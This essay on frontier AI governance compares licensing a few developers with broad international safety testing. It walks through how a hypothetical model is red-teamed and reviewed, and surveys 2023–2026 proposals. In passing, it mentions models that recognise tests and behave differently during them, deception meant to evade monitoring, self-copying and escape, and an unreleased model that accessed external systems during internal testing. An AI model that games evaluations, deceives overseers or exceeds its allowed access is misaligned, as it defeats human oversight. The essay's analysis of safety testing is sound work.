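# Broad International Participation or Licensed Developers in Frontier AI Safety Testing

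## What frontier safety testing is and who can take part

Frontier safety testing measures whether the most capable AI models have dangerous capabilities or behave dangerously, and whether their safeguards work. Developers do most of it themselves. Government institutes and outside research groups do some too, usually because a developer has given them access. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about who should take part. Some argue that a few developers should hold licences for frontier work, and that an authority that tests their models should be able to refuse or withdraw permission. Others argue that many developers, governments and evaluators from many countries should join in the testing and share their methods and results.

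A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model (one that can write code, answer questions and do many other kinds of task) that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, uses much the same definition. As newer models improve, a model can fall behind the frontier without changing. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed amount of computing power. That is sensible for a survey but awkward for a law, because companies need to know in advance whether they are covered.

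### One model on its way to release

Suppose a developer has almost finished training a model called Heron. Even developers struggle to predict from a new model's design what it will be able to do, so the company's staff test it. The company may also give outsiders early access, meaning access before the public release, often to checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved partway through training. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch.

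Testers first check Heron for dangerous capabilities, using fixed sets of questions and practical exercises such as breaking into a simulated company network or planning the laboratory work behind a pathogen. For GPT-5, the outside assessments that OpenAI arranged covered long stretches of autonomous work, scheming and deception, the feasibility of laboratory plans, and offensive cybersecurity. A fair test has to show the most the model can do, so testers give it tools, reword the instructions and let it reason for longer. This is called capability elicitation, and it can change the results considerably. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the same model reliably does better on many tasks with more time to think. Two teams with different budgets could therefore both test Heron honestly and get different scores.

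Suppose Heron does well on the network exercise and badly on the biology one. The good score is more informative than the bad one, because the testers may have failed to draw out Heron's ability in biology, or Heron may have recognised the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and behave differently during tests, which has made testing before release harder to trust.

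Next, testers attack the safeguards. Heron's developer has trained it to refuse requests for attack code and has put filters around it. A red team, a group that plays the part of an adversary, looks for "jailbreaks", tricks that get past those defences. If it finds one in the second week, the developer repairs the filter and the team tries again. What a red team finds depends on who is in it, how many rounds of attack it gets and which tools the model can use. Its failure to find a problem does not show that the risk is low. A good report therefore separates what Heron could do with no safeguards from how much risk remains with them in place.

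Developers often publish a version of that report as a "system card" and keep the rest private. Some of this secrecy has a safety rationale. Canada's AI safety institute has argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods while withholding dangerous test material and the details of successful jailbreaks.

Someone then decides whether and how to release the model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, bars the release of a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development as well. A group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Heron's developer could hold the model back, offer it to a small group first, or sell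 access through an online service where it can watch for misuse and close accounts. It could also publish Heron's weights, the trained parameters, which would make Heron an open-weight model. Anyone could then download, run and modify it, and the developer could not withdraw it.

In this example, everyone who decides whether the risk is acceptable answers to the developer. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no established way to validate a developer's judgement, before release, that a risk is acceptable. Licensing and broad participation are both partly proposals for filling that gap.

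### Four questions in one

People arguing about who should be "involved" tend to conflate four questions: who may build a model like Heron, who must submit one for testing, who may test it, and whose results, if bad, can delay, restrict or stop its release.

Each of these questions can be answered independently of the others. A foreign institute might test Heron more thoroughly than anybody else and have no say in what happens next. An authority might block Heron based on the developer's own paperwork, without running any tests. A law might require every large developer to submit its models but still let anyone build one. In 2026 OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in the United States, with common testing and independent assessment. Those two requirements affect who must submit a model and who may test it, and they could apply with or without a licence requirement.

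Under the strict form of licensing, a single system settles all four questions. Only licence holders may build frontier models. They must submit every model that the rule covers, the authority tests it or picks the testers, and the authority's verdict counts. Under broad participation, developers need no permission to build frontier models. Many developers submit models, whether under a law or by agreement, and institutes and evaluators from many countries test them. The results count wherever a government or a developer has agreed to rely on them. In time, this could lead to mutual recognition, an agreement between jurisdictions to accept each other's test results or certificates.

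The two options directly conflict only on who may build frontier AI. A licensing authority could invite institutes from five countries to test each licensed developer's models, and treat their findings as its own. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, would make licences conditional on verified evaluations during training, before release and afterwards, but this condition would not require testers to come from any particular country. It would also be possible, though less natural, to let anyone build while one national authority runs all the tests that matter.

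### What each legal form lets an authority do

People use "licence", "approval" and "certification" loosely in this debate, although they give an authority quite different powers.

The weakest form is a voluntary testing agreement, in which a developer promises testers access. The authority can do only what the developer has agreed to, and only while the developer continues to agree. Voluntary arrangements can also cover much more than testing. In October 2026 the White House and leading AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation.

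Registration obliges a developer to tell an authority that it exists, or that it plans a large training run. The authority gains information and can penalise developers that fail to register, but it cannot refuse permission. Disclosure laws are similar. California and New York require developers to disclose what their frontier models can do, but Just Security noted that neither state's law lets a regulator halt a release. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the thinking in California is that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims.

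Certification means that a body checks a product or an organisation against a published standard. The body can withhold the certificate, which has little effect if certification is optional but amounts to a ban if the law requires a certificate for sale. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the American airwaves, gives the example of the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo. The toy gave off a weak radio signal, so it had to meet the FCC's standard for such signals, but the manufacturer could design the rest of it freely.

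Pre-release approval is permission to release one model. The authority can use it to keep Heron off the market, but cannot control how the developer uses Heron internally, and has no power over the developer's next model until that model is ready for release.

A licence is permission that a developer must have before training or releasing certain models, and the authority can refuse, limit or withdraw it. This is the greatest of these powers because it can affect the company's whole frontier business. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities".

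Older industries combine the forms. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) gives two American examples: aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design and, separately, the manufacture of copies, and the builder of a nuclear reactor needs a construction permit and an operating licence. Under de facto licensing, a system is voluntary on paper, but developers do not release a model without government agreement. The Center for American Progress saw this in the United States in 2026, when OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Cato Institute pointed out that the executive order behind the process disclaimed any licensing regime.

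An authority also has to decide whether to license hardware, training, deployment or some combination. Smith separates these three stages, and LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* makes nearly the same division. In Smith's illustration, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. A licence for release alone does nothing about thieves copying a model from a badly secured data centre, or a model causing trouble while still in the laboratory. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported a case of the second danger, in which an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. The company tightened its controls, paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and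 reward) and began preparing a new version of its framework.

A government could also move from one form to another. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) sketches a path in which companies at first only notify the government of large training runs, later must submit a risk assessment before each one, and eventually may need the regulator's approval to start a run.

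### How many developers a licence leaves

An authority can open a licence to anyone who qualifies, so licensing need not limit a field to a few companies. The FCC, for example, oversees more than three million licences, including those for amateur radio. Brookings describes a licence as "an act of exclusion", which is legally correct because nobody without one may do the licensed activity. How many developers hold one depends on what it costs to reach the frontier and meet the conditions, and on where the threshold is set.

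Cost already keeps nearly everyone from developing frontier systems. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that these systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms produce them. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager likewise expected the rules they proposed in *Frontier AI Regulation* to bind only a handful of well-resourced companies.

The threshold is harder to get right. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, used a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Critics objected that as computing got cheaper, a fixed threshold would cover more and more developers who were nowhere near the frontier, and legislators added a second test of at least $100 million in computing costs. A compute threshold also seems able to miss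 capable models. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

They propose covering companies instead of models, for example by annual spending on AI research. That would keep the number of licence holders small, but it would miss a dangerous model from a company that spends little. A threshold based on capability avoids both errors, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law requires a test.

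### Testers and the institutions behind them

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models or develops ways to test them. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. China is not a member. The Network holds joint testing exercises, in which institutes from several countries run agreed tests on the same models and compare results, and it also writes guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces the Network's first best-practice document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping test settings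 comparable and eliciting a model's full ability. Institutes mainly measure models, and whether a government can act on the results depends on the laws under which its institute operates.

Independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, belong neither to a developer nor to a government. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw step-by-step reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which confidential facts it could disclose, and it then wrote a public report. Some evaluators now work on the developer's premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of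 how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviours such as deception and manipulation. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In arrangements like these, the developer has a large say in who may test its models and how much they may examine.

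Both options would need institutions that many countries lack. The World Internet Conference used public information to assess 24 countries. Fewer than 40% had relatively stable arrangements for red-teaming and safety auditing, and fewer than 30% had them for recognising one another's certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders. About a fifth had them for mitigating risks and controlling deployment, which a licensing authority would have to do well. The countries were chosen partly because public information about them was available, so countries outside the sample probably have fewer of these arrangements.

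Smith's licensing body would need its own technical staff, money, computing power, and the authority to react quickly. The World Internet Conference suggests that countries start by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and only gradually explore mutual recognition. The table compares the two options in their basic forms.

| Task | A small set of licensed developers | Broad international participation |
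|---|---|---|
| Controlling who builds | A licensing authority that can refuse, limit or withdraw permission | None needed; at most a register of developers |
| Choosing which models to test | A legal threshold, and a body that keeps it up to date | A scope that governments and developers agree on, or national laws |
| Running the tests | The authority's own laboratory, or testers it approves | AI safety institutes in many countries, independent evaluators, and secure early access for both |
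| Making results comparable | One set of licence conditions | Shared test methods and joint testing exercises |
| Acting on a bad result | Inspectors, penalties and a route of appeal | Each government's own powers, the developer's commitments and, later, mutual recognition |

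## The case for a small set of licensed developers

The case for licensing is mainly about timing. Under liability law, a company can sell a product and pay damages later if it hurts people. Supporters of licensing think that would be too late for a frontier model, because the harm could be enormous and by then nobody may be able to recall the model. They want an authority involved while developers are still training and deploying. None of the main licensing proposals sets a number of licences, so a small group of developers is a predicted result of licensing rather than a requirement.

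### From licences to compulsory tests

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences. He also asked for independent audits and for safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework in which an independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models and could audit applicants.

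Anderljung and colleagues had set out the reasoning in July. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and nobody may notice them before release. Once many people are using a model, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Models can also spread quickly to people who get round the safeguards. They doubted that voluntary certification would be enough, and suggested either a supervisory authority that could punish developers for breaking safety standards, or a licence to deploy frontier models and perhaps to develop them. They also worried about overregulation. The 24 authors, who did not necessarily endorse every claim, included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which such rules might cover.

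*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an unsigned proposal that seems to date from 2023, would require a company to have one licence to gather more than about 1,000 advanced AI chips, another to train a model with more than 10^27 bit operations (just beyond the frontier at the time, and over $10 million of computing), and a third to release the model. It argues that an authority can hardly control release without knowing who is training models, because anyone can upload a model file anonymously. Developers could hide their training, so the authority also needs to know who has the chips. Chips are the easiest to track because they are physical objects and only a few product lines matter.

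Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from September 2025, was milder than their framework. Developers of the largest models would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code and weights on request. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But a developer that cooperated could release its model whatever the tests found. The department would also have to recommend permanent rules to Congress, so the bill might have led to licences later.

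OpenAI's June 2026 plan was similar. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. US state laws were also modest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed while those close to industry practice became law.

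Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for more that same month. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that the company had previously supported only transparency laws because it feared that early legislation would produce pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview convinced him that the dangers had arrived, and he now wanted rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the release. Quartz (2026) reported that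 the proposed threshold was 10^25 operations and would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending.

Under this plan, developers could release a tested model unless the authority vetoed it. This differs slightly from pre-release approval, which would make them wait for the authority to agree. The plan is also not a licence, because nobody would need permission to train a model.

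In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which would give the government a narrow veto over AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results, and evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than under existing law. Anthropic's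 head of federal affairs replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic then said it would revise the text, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

By the end of November, Amodei (2026) was asking for considerably more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed that developers assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could stop a training run as well as a release. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. Only third-party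 testers would be licensed. Even so, Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, says the plan comes close to "a license to train", because an agency could stop a model whose abilities had outrun its safeguards. The agency would have that power, but a developer could still begin training without permission. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that complying with the rules should not protect a company from being sued.

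| Proposal | Permission needed in advance | What the government can do about a bad result | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's agency, May 2023 | To work above a set level of capability | Withdraw the licence | Licence |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023 | To develop advanced general-purpose models | Refuse or withdraw the licence | Licence |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | None, but the developer must take part in testing | Nothing, if the developer has cooperated | Compulsory test |
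| OpenAI's plan, June 2026 | None, but CAISI gets a fixed period for testing | Nothing under the plan itself | Compulsory test |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | None, but a third party must test the model | Block or reverse the release | Compulsory test with a veto |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | None, but registered evaluators assess the developer periodically | Block the model if very large harm is imminent | Compulsory test with a narrow veto |
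| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | None, but the developer must assess risks at the start of training | Block release, internal use or training | Compulsory test with a wide veto |

### How a strict regime would handle one model

No single proposal covers every stage in detail, but together the proposals describe most of what would happen to Heron, the imaginary model from the earlier example.

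Heron's developer first estimates how many operations the training run will need, to work out whether the rule applies, and declares the figure. At this point the authority sees little except the declaration. The unsigned proposal would let the authority check the figure by requiring the owners of large chip clusters to report big computing jobs as well. It would also make evasion a crime.

The company then applies for a licence. The authority examines the company more than the model, looking at its risk management, security, testing plans and incident reporting arrangements. It can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Smith leaves open whether one licence should cover every stage or each stage needs its own. He also suggests a cheaper variant, in which a developer needs a licence only for release but must then show that it trained the model safely.

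The authority has the most power over Heron before training, but also the least evidence about it, because there is no model to test yet. It has to rely on indirect evidence: the planned amount of computing, the training methods, the developer's forecast of the model's capabilities, and the previous model's test results. Anderljung and colleagues suggest two standards that would fit this stage: a risk assessment before training, and no large jumps in capability from one generation to the next. The authority could approve the run, insist on a smaller one or refuse.

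The evidence improves once training starts. Smith wants regular evaluations, which would let the authority pause the run if a checkpoint proved unexpectedly good at, say, finding software flaws. When Heron is finished, the authority receives the model, the developer's results and those of outside testers. The authority can then allow unrestricted release, require safeguards or forbid release. The unsigned proposal sets lighter requirements for a model that people can use only through the developer's website, because the developer can still fix it. Smith would require the developer to demonstrate that the model behaves safely. Because the science of evaluation is in its infancy, as Smith admits, a regulator that applied this requirement literally might never approve a model.

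Security conditions apply throughout. Smith's list includes secure buildings and hardware, limits on who can access the weights, and programmes to identify employees who might leak them. Amodei adds regular penetration testing, in which hired attackers try to break in. An inspector can check most of this directly, without settling difficult questions about what Heron might do.

After release, the developer monitors what people ask Heron and what it answers, and reports serious incidents. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) offers one possible definition of these incidents, which covers theft of the weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its own developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Anderljung and colleagues would repeat the risk assessment whenever important new information appeared,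 such as a technique that makes existing models more capable. Amodei's embedded evaluators would add information about whether the company's staff follow the procedures it has described to the authority.

If the developer breaks a condition, the authority can order a repair, restrict or suspend Heron, or withdraw the company's licence. Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a defined administrative process, so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret. The threat of withdrawing a licence is probably weaker than it looks, because if only five companies hold licences and thousands of businesses depend on each, the companies know that closing one would do a lot of damage.

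Smith found no obvious agency to do this work. The Commerce Department gained AI duties under a 2023 executive order. The Energy Department has the national laboratories, large computers and long experience with nuclear secrets. The 2025 bill would give the work to Energy, while Commerce has that role in Anthropic's draft.

### The comparison with medicines

Drug approval is the precedent people most often have in mind for a strict regime. In the United States, a company tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, then files its plans with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before giving the drug to people. It runs larger and larger trials and submits the results. The burden of proof is on the company, which has to show that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. After approval, the FDA collects reports of side effects and can withdraw the drug.

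Under licensing, more people face the risk only as the evidence improves, and companies pay for good experiments because they cannot sell anything without them.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell discuss "approval regulation", which requires experiments and makes permission depend on the results. They think it would fit frontier AI badly if governments copied it in a simple way. The product is hard to define, because Heron changes when its developer retrains it and again when a customer connects it to new tools, whereas a tablet is the same in every pharmacy. A drug trial measures chosen outcomes in chosen patients, but nobody can list all the ways a frontier model might cause harm, let alone give each a probability. A drug's side effects mostly fall on the person who takes it, while a cyberattack planned with Heron harms people who have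 never used it. Responsibility is also divided among chip owners, developers and the businesses that build on the model. Carpenter and Ezell still think regulators could overcome some of these problems by learning from other kinds of AI rules and from better tests.

Speed is a further problem. Amodei says that drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the American or European system, while AI took only four years to go from barely being able to program to writing most of the leading AI companies' software. A regulator working at the pace of drug approval would be approving AI systems that were already obsolete. Amodei names drugs, along with cars and aircraft, as precedents for regulating AI, but he also complains that drug regulators are too pessimistic about new products and wants them to move faster.

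These objections are weaker against the burden of proof than against the rest of the comparison. A government could require developers to make the case that their systems are safe without copying clinical trials, and several of the arguments for licensing depend on that requirement.

### What the arguments depend on

An authority can examine five companies much more closely than it could examine five hundred. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its comments on OpenAI's plan, counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that at this scale a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This argument assumes that the dangerous models come from those five companies and that the authority has enough capable staff, but licensing guarantees neither. There are few frontier developers because frontier training is expensive,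 and there would be few without licences. The authority would also have far more than five things to inspect, since under Amodei's plan every new frontier training run and internal deployment needs its own assessment. Smith points out that most of the expertise to check these is in industry and universities. But licensing would give companies a reason to want a well-staffed regulator, because their models would have to wait whenever the authority fell behind. Under OpenAI's plan, the models would be released anyway.

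A licence requirement also has more force than a test report. If testers report that Heron could help somebody build a pathogen, the developer can dispute the report and release Heron anyway, which it cannot do if the authority refuses permission. But a refusal is only useful if the authority knows when to refuse and is willing to do it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving the government this power but expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

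Supporters of licensing can reasonably reply that weak tests make the default more important, because many results will be unclear. After an unclear result, the model is released if the government only has a veto, but waits if it needs a licence. The word "imminent" in Anthropic's October draft would have put an especially heavy burden of proof on the government, since a model that could help someone make a pathogen over the course of a year might be very dangerous without posing an imminent risk. Reversing the burden also has drawbacks. Some harmless models would wait for months because of a vague suspicion, and vague standards give officials room to punish companies they dislike, which is why Amodei asks for safeguards against political favouritism.

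Licensing might also keep model weights and methods for breaking safeguards in fewer hands. Each copy of the weights could be stolen, and each tester who knows how to break the safeguards could leak the method. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023, and people were soon adapting it for their own purposes. Having fewer developers, under strict security conditions, should mean fewer leaks. But this would contain dangerous capabilities only if the remaining sites were well defended and outsiders could not soon build something equivalent, which depends on how fast capabilities spread. There is some reason to doubt the defences. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident caused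 the delay, but one of the richest and most safety-minded developers still thought it needed more time. A less careful company might not have delayed training. A licensing authority could have required it to, as could a law that set security standards without licensing.

The same six-week delay matters to the argument about racing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He later called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company loses ground if it waits six weeks and its rivals do not, so the rule has to cover every rival that matters. That looks achievable for a handful of American companies, although Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to giving the head of the leading one so much influence over the pace. Covering foreign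 companies is much harder. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. Amodei also wants talks with China, combined with export controls on chips, but he rejects a general pause and seems more hopeful about what domestic rules can achieve.

The rule also has to cover the activity that companies are racing on, because a licence that applied only to releases would leave them free to race inside their own laboratories. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that delaying a large training run by six weeks, while other research carries on, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A 60-to-90-day wait before using each improved model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. These are medians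 from a speculative model with wide uncertainty, and the second estimate assumes that the wait applies to every improvement from January 2027. The gap between them is still large enough to matter, because a regulator that delayed the wrong activity could burden companies while barely slowing progress.

The last argument is that some releases can't be undone, above all the publication of a model's weights. The unsigned proposal would require a licence only for the first publication, on the grounds that later enforcement is hopeless when individuals can cheaply modify a published model and upload the result anonymously. Irreversibility is a strong reason to require permission before developers publish weights, but a weaker reason to require it for hosted models, which developers can still repair or shut down. It also gives some support to licensing training, because nobody can undo a model's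 theft or escape either.

However, it assumes that the danger can be detected beforehand. Testers can try adapting Heron for harmful purposes and see how far they get, but they cannot try techniques that nobody has invented yet. Repeating the risk assessment later partly solves this problem for a hosted model, but once a model's weights are published, a new assessment might reveal a serious danger that no authority could do anything about. A cautious regulator would therefore have grounds to refuse almost every open-weight release at the frontier, including many that would have turned out to be harmless. Those refusals would achieve little if a developer outside its jurisdiction published an equally capable model.

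## The case for broad international participation

A licensing authority has no power over developers in other countries, and most countries have no frontier developers to license. Their governments still have to deal with the effects of frontier models. Supporters of broad participation want those governments to share in the testing, and they want common standards for developers everywhere.

### What leaders and companies asked for

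Government leaders set out this view in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched on 21 September. They and the other signatories call on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks. They call on governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also call on members of the United Nations (UN) to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

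"Mandatory" is a slightly odd word in a demand addressed to companies, since only governments can mandate testing. The signatories neither ask for licences nor rule them out.

At its launch the Call had 22 signatories: leaders or ministers from 20 countries (two of them from Finland) and the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The list stayed open, and a day later *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission as signatories. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by then. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because most frontier developers are in those two countries and the plan depends on access to their models. Britain and France were not hostile to the idea,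 and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement when his country leads the G20.

Støre had explained his thinking a few days earlier in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), saying that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products. Stubb argued in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) that countries can compete over AI, cooperate or withdraw, and should cooperate. Frustration with Washington also played a part. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes leaders who think the United States is reluctant to address the risks of a technology that is driving its stock market and economic growth.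 When Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, about the plan, Carney agreed within ten minutes.

On 23 September the UN Security Council met to discuss AI, at France's request. *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio complained that a small group in a handful of countries was making the decisions. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and scientists who are truly independent of the companies. He also wanted developers to have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy, and frontier AI to require a licence, as medicine, aviation and nuclear energy do. Bengio, one of the best-known advocates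 of international cooperation, therefore treats it as compatible with licensing.

Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. He also asked for secure channels that governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could use to warn each other about new weaknesses. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei proposed three areas of cooperation. The first is narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second is evaluation and verification systems that let states check what models can do and whether others are keeping their promises. The third is common testing standards, with a system for notifying countries of serious incidents.

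The two leading AI powers were much less enthusiastic. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure", as AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted every country to be free to choose its own AI technology, recommended open-source models and warned against cliques that force others to take sides. Each country was offering the rest of the world access to its technology but no role in checking it.

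The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a larger and quieter meeting, had taken place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes it as the first time that all UN members had gathered specifically to discuss governing AI. The members had preliminary findings from the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. Roberto Viola, who spoke for the EU, worried that the political debate was moving faster than the evidence, and hoped the panel would give governments an agreed factual baseline. The Dialogue is the most inclusive of these gatherings, but it is a forum for discussion and has no power over any developer.

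### The institutions and their powers

The easiest institution to create is a set of joint promises by companies from different countries. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including one from China, promised to publish safety frameworks defining the risks they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. About a dozen companies had published a framework by the spring of 2025. Some of the others missed the deadline, and nobody could penalise them. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work towards red lines for AI risk and compatible guidelines for safety testing. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* criticised their statement for lacking specificity.

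The Seoul promises produced documents that outsiders can read and hold the companies to, such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, but no shared limits. Two and a half years later, on 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it still contained no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked enforcement power. Six countries and ten companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google and Meta, which had joined the Seoul commitments, were not among them, nor was any Chinese company.

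A team in Singapore and one in Ottawa can compare results only if they share standards for the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts it gets and the scoring. The signatories in Paris promised a common evaluation framework that builds on existing ones. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and set up a public repository, which could hold benchmarks, red-teaming protocols and stress-test results. The repository would help poorer institutes a great deal, but it would also make it easier for developers to train their models on the test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the testers would need to keep some questions private.

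Nobody has to follow a standard until a law or contract requires it. The Paris signatories seem to have understood this, because they also promised strict compliance with the safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. That leaves national governments to compel compliance. It is less clear how much verification there will be. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among its urgent priorities, but the version the Canadian government posted omits it.

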